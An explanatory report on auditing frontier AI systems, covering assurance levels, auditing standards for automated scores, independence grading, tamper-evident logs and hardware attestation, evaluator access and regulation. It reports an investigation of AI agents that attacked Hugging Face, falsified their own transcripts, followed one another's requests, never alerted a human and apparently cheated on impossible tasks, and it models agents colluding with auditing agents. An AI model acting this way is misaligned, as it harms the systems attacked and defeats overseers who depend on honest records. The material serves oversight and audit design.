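*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to reduce these risks. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would then have to trust a summary it can't fully check.

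They also propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain from such a system. Developers have an interest in limiting access, so it makes sense to judge each request for access by the question it would help answer.

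### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can and can't establish with an unusual mix of access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and the company had agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

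About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5% or so of the agents. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. However, they questioned nine researchers and received transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which API customers don't normally see.

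The amount of data mattered a great deal. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board, which was an independent record, and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only 3 of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

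For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for 6 more. They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which a report based on the first selection would have missed.

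Reading so much text took far more computing power than any probe in Goyal's study. OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 of API credits that the investigators used and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them about an attack that copies of it had taken part in.

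| Question | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | A detailed sequence of events, with a small part of the activity missing |
| Did any agent alert a human? | They found none that did, and only three to six that considered it |
| Did the test contribute? | Probably, because many tasks were impossible and this led agents to look for ways to cheat |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Outside the agreed scope |
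| Would the agents have done something worse? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards and repairs adequate? | Outside the agreed scope |

The answer about the test is plausible, but the investigators couldn't confirm it by giving the main model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still cheated. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators couldn't pursue this either. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and could take weeks or months.

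OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but the investigators had seen the material before OpenAI removed it.

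## Independence, records and legal duties

Financial auditors often can't value an oil field or a pension scheme themselves, so they use experts, and their profession has rules on when they may do so. These rules don't bind AI testers, but most of them can be applied with little change when an auditor relies on an evaluator's automated score.

### When auditors may use other people's work

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* leaves sole responsibility for the audit opinion with the auditor. The auditor may accept an expert's findings as evidence after checking the work, but is still responsible for the opinion if those findings turn out to be wrong.

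The auditor checks both the expert and the work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes the international version, defines competence as the expert's level of expertise, and capability as the ability to use it in the circumstances, for instance with enough time and resources. Objectivity concerns the effects of bias, conflicts of interest and other people's influence. The work itself has to be adequate for the auditor's purpose. Here is how an auditor could apply each test to an automated score:

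| Test | What to check in an automated score |
|---|---|
| Competence | Whether the evaluator knows both the subject and this kind of testing |
| Capability | Whether it had enough access, time and computing power |
| Objectivity | Who paid, who could block publication, and what other business the evaluator has with the developer |
| Adequacy: findings | Whether the score fits other evidence, such as customer complaints |
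| Adequacy: methods | The harness, the grader's error rates and the rule for combining marks |
| Adequacy: source data | The test items, the answer key and the logs |

The auditor also has to understand the expert's field well enough to evaluate the work. For an AI score, that includes knowing that an evaluator may count one success in five attempts as a pass.

In January 2026, the IAASB explicitly prohibited auditors from using an expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or if nobody can reduce the threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. Ethical rules may also forbid using the work when the auditor can't find out whether the expert meets these requirements. From 15 December 2026, the prohibition applies to engagements under ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. An accountancy firm would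 probably follow this standard if it gave an opinion on an AI system.

The applicable rules also depend on who commissioned the score. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500 (Updated June 2013)* (2013), an older edition of the standard on audit evidence, distinguishes the auditor's own expert from one the company hired. An evaluator that works for the developer resembles the company's expert. The auditor may still use the evaluator's score after assessing the evaluator's competence and objectivity and whether the work supports the particular claim. If the developer ran the test itself, the auditor needs evidence that the results are accurate and complete.

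Evidence from independent outside sources is generally more reliable, but the FRC warns of exceptions, such as a source that doesn't know the subject. A public leaderboard independent of the developer can also be an exception if it shows only the best of several private versions of a model. Chatbot Arena, for example, showed only the best of 27 private versions of Meta's models.

Auditors can check a score much as they check accounts. They can recalculate it from the individual marks, repeat part of the test, and question the people who ran it, although questioning alone is usually not enough. What they sample depends on the error they suspect. To find overstated debts, an auditor examines the debts in a company's books, but to find understated debts, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for example at later payments. An auditor who suspects that a score is too high needs to read answers that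 passed. The imaginary lender's judge passed about 18 bad answers out of 500, and an auditor who read only the failed answers would not find them.

### Three scales of independence

Professional codes generally treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too simple for audits of AI agents, especially when the auditor uses AI as well. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

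| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and host | The tested system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The company that keeps the logs |
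| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who fabricates records before they enter a sealed log |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure on any one scale can produce an undeserved good opinion. A regulator's auditor gets a 0 if it uses the audited company's model and believes that model's account of its own actions.

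Suppose the developer of the lender's model pays an outside firm for a test. The firm uses an LLM judge that is another version of the same model and keeps ordinary logs. The test's grades are 2, 1 and 1, so the overall grade is 1. Switching to another vendor's judge and tools would raise the middle grade to 2, but the overall grade would stay at 1 because of the logs. If the developer won't disclose which components its system uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1, since nobody can confirm that the components differ from the auditor's.

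An exact-match grader contains no trained model, so it can score 3 on the middle scale if it also gets its data by a separate route. That score means only that the grader is unlikely to share the blind spots of the model it grades. It would still give wrong marks if the answer key were wrong.

### Why a second opinion may add little

The middle scale matters because two reviewers who miss the same faults are hardly better than one. If the audited system and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

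chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, the chance is 1% if the misses are unrelated, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always coincide. More reviewers of the same kind help less than one might expect. A panel of n reviewers is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine LLM judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, no panel of any size would be worth more than about 2.3 independent judges.

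To compare whole audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an agent that checks invoices and considered four faults that its own checks had missed: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, a log that an operator has rewritten, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. They then calculated how often each audit would find and report the fault:

| Audit | Three grades | Overall grade | Faults found and reported, for the kind it handles worst |
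|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and fixed rules, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different vendor's tools, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different models and fixed rules, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
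| Regulator's auditor, different models and fixed rules, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |

The audits with ordinary logs score 0% because of the model's assumption that a rewritten log leaves nothing to find. For faults that do leave a trace, the first audit scores 5.9%, because its second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed and the internal team reports 60% of those.

None of these percentages comes from a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 60% and assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause in common with the audited system. Under a less favourable assumption about mixing different models, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The calculation does show that if shared models fail together, hiring an outside firm that uses the same model achieves little.

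The overall grade can hide how much an audit team finds. The internal team with attested records gets a 1 overall but finds more than the outside firm, which gets a 2 on every measure. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to publish all three numbers.

### Why a person has to sign

Under the protocol, AI systems may collect evidence and suggest explanations, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must issue it. This agrees with the FRC's rule on sole responsibility. A regulator can question or discipline a person, and a person can refuse to sign, whereas grading software produces a score even if half the logs are missing.

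A signature adds little if the signer can't tell whether the software worked. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an FRC review that found none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

### How much confidence an audit can support

Independence is only part of what makes an audit convincing. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much an auditor has examined and so how confident the conclusion can be. The costs are rough guesses:

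| Level | Duration and cost | Typical work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Runs private tests through an API and reads selected documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews staff and checks that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud |
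| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Monitors continuously and may examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An automated score on its own supports at most the kind of conclusion reached at AAL-1, such as that a three-week test through an API found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers one system, for a limited time, with one kind of access. The company may be using riskier versions internally that the auditor never saw.

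AAL-2 includes both running new tests and checking the developer's tests. New tests can find problems that the developer overlooked or left out, but the results may differ from the developer's only because the harness or items are different. Repeating the developer's test shows whether the published figure is genuine, but it also repeats any flaw in the design. For example, an auditor could repeat the lender's 200-question test perfectly and learn nothing about unusual mortgages.

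Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses their requests without good reason. Under a similar rule, financial auditors treat a refusal to give a written statement as evidence.

### Plans and logs that nobody can quietly change

Full logs, exact versions and settings let a second person repeat a test, but they are not enough for an auditor to rely on the score if the evaluator ran several tests and reported only the best result, or altered the logs afterwards.

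Registering a plan in advance deals with the first problem. Before the test, the evaluator records the items, the model version, the number of runs, the grader and the pass mark, and gives the plan to someone else for safekeeping. If the plan must stay secret, the evaluator can publish its hash instead. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. When the evaluator later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

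If the lender registers one run of 500 questions with a pass mark of 85%, it can't later lower the mark to 80% without readers noticing. But it could still run the test privately ten times and register the plan only when it knew which settings worked. An auditor can look for this by comparing the registered runs with the API provider's usage records.

Hashes can protect the logs too. Software calculates a hash for each of the 500 answers, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this until one is left. The evaluator sends this final hash to an outside witness. If anyone later changes an answer, the recalculated final hash won't match the witness's copy. The evaluator can prove that a particular answer was in the original log by supplying about nine other hashes instead of the whole log. If the records are also signed, the evidence gets a grade of 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. It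 doesn't get a 3 because the evaluator could have invented the answers before calculating the hashes.

### What secure hardware proves

Attestation closes that gap by having the hardware vouch for what ran. The test takes place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't normally look into or change. An auditor could then check the test as follows:

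1. The developer and evaluator publish hashes of the model and the testing software, which don't reveal the files themselves.
2. The processor calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware maker.
3. The enclave signs each answer with a key that exists only inside it.
4. The auditor confirms that the hashes match, the signatures are valid and the answers are in the witnessed log.
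5. The auditor repeats the most important checks with different software.

If all the checks succeed, the auditor has strong evidence that this model and this software produced these answers. This would settle which version the evaluator tested, which a model name in a report can't do.

Attestation doesn't show that the answers are right or that the judge marked them fairly. An attested judge can still ignore the June condition on a repayment fee. Attestation doesn't show that the evaluator ran no other tests, and it can't show that customers get the same model unless the developer also attests the live product. The auditor has to trust the hardware too, and researchers have found ways to extract information from enclaves.

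A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A hash of a partly read page is still valid, so they want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what the record was drawn from, and what was left out and why. Attestation might have shown that nobody had edited the first transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, but not that most of the agents' activity was missing from them.

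The technology is also immature for large models. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested enclaves on Nvidia chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only for small systems not in commercial use. Another approach, verifiable inference, uses a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, but Ghanem and Al-Bander say it isn't ready for practical use with the largest models.

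### Who pays and who controls publication

Records can show what an evaluator did, but not which tests it skipped to keep a client. Most outside audits of algorithms are done by firms that the audited company pays. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

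Control over access and publication can affect an evaluator's independence as much as money. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. People with such access are often called embedded evaluators. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

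UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access, with METR the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops and office space, and it encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can request the removal of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

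Evaluators in the middle tier may also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. A reader who sees only good results from that tier can't tell whether bad ones went unpublished.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, shows why the terms of an assessment matter. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the terms, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

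ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said that the project is separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and began well before it, and that the removals therefore don't show how the new terms will work.

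METR published a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the access hadn't made METR compliant. But the disagreement doesn't let an outside auditor check METR's reasoning, so anyone who relies on the report is relying mainly on METR's competence and objectivity.

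### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised on 12 September to expand outside evaluators' access. About three weeks later, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026).

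Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

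OpenAI denies that it dismissed the researchers for raising concerns. In its 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

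Neither account includes enough evidence to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The dispute matters to an auditor whichever side is right, because interviews are one of the few ways to learn about tests that a company ran but didn't report, and staff will say less if they don't know what they may share. An access agreement should state in writing what employees can tell the auditor, and protect those who stay within those terms.

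### What laws and voluntary rules require

Existing rules have more to say about who does the testing than about what makes a score good evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare several of them with their three scales:

| Rule | Relevant requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logging, and an assessment by the provider itself or by an outside body | Whether the logs are tamper-evident and whether the grader shares a model with the system |
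| ISO/IEC 42006:2025, for bodies that certify AI management systems | Impartial certifiers | Shared models and the quality of evidence |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, since 2023 | The same |
| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit, for the public sector | Self-assessment, with outside testing and logging among the options | How independent the testers must be and how much a log proves |

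The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Until then, assessments of these systems are largely voluntary.

The rules compared here do not appear to exclude automated scores. A provider that is allowed to assess its own high-risk system could include such a score in its evidence, even if it ran the test itself. If an outside body does the assessment, it would have to decide how much weight to give the score. Under the UK toolkit, a team could lower its risk rating by recording that independent people had tested its system, even if the testers had used the same model family and the operator could rewrite the logs.

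The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating the score itself, through the validity and reproducibility requirements that the International Network points out. An automated score with complete settings and logs could meet the reproducibility requirement fairly easily. Proving external validity would require evidence from outside the benchmark, such as a field trial.

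In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could cite an outside evaluator's automated score as a sign that it had kept this pledge, but readers can't determine from the pledge alone how deep the evaluator's access was or whether the company could have blocked the publication of a bad result.
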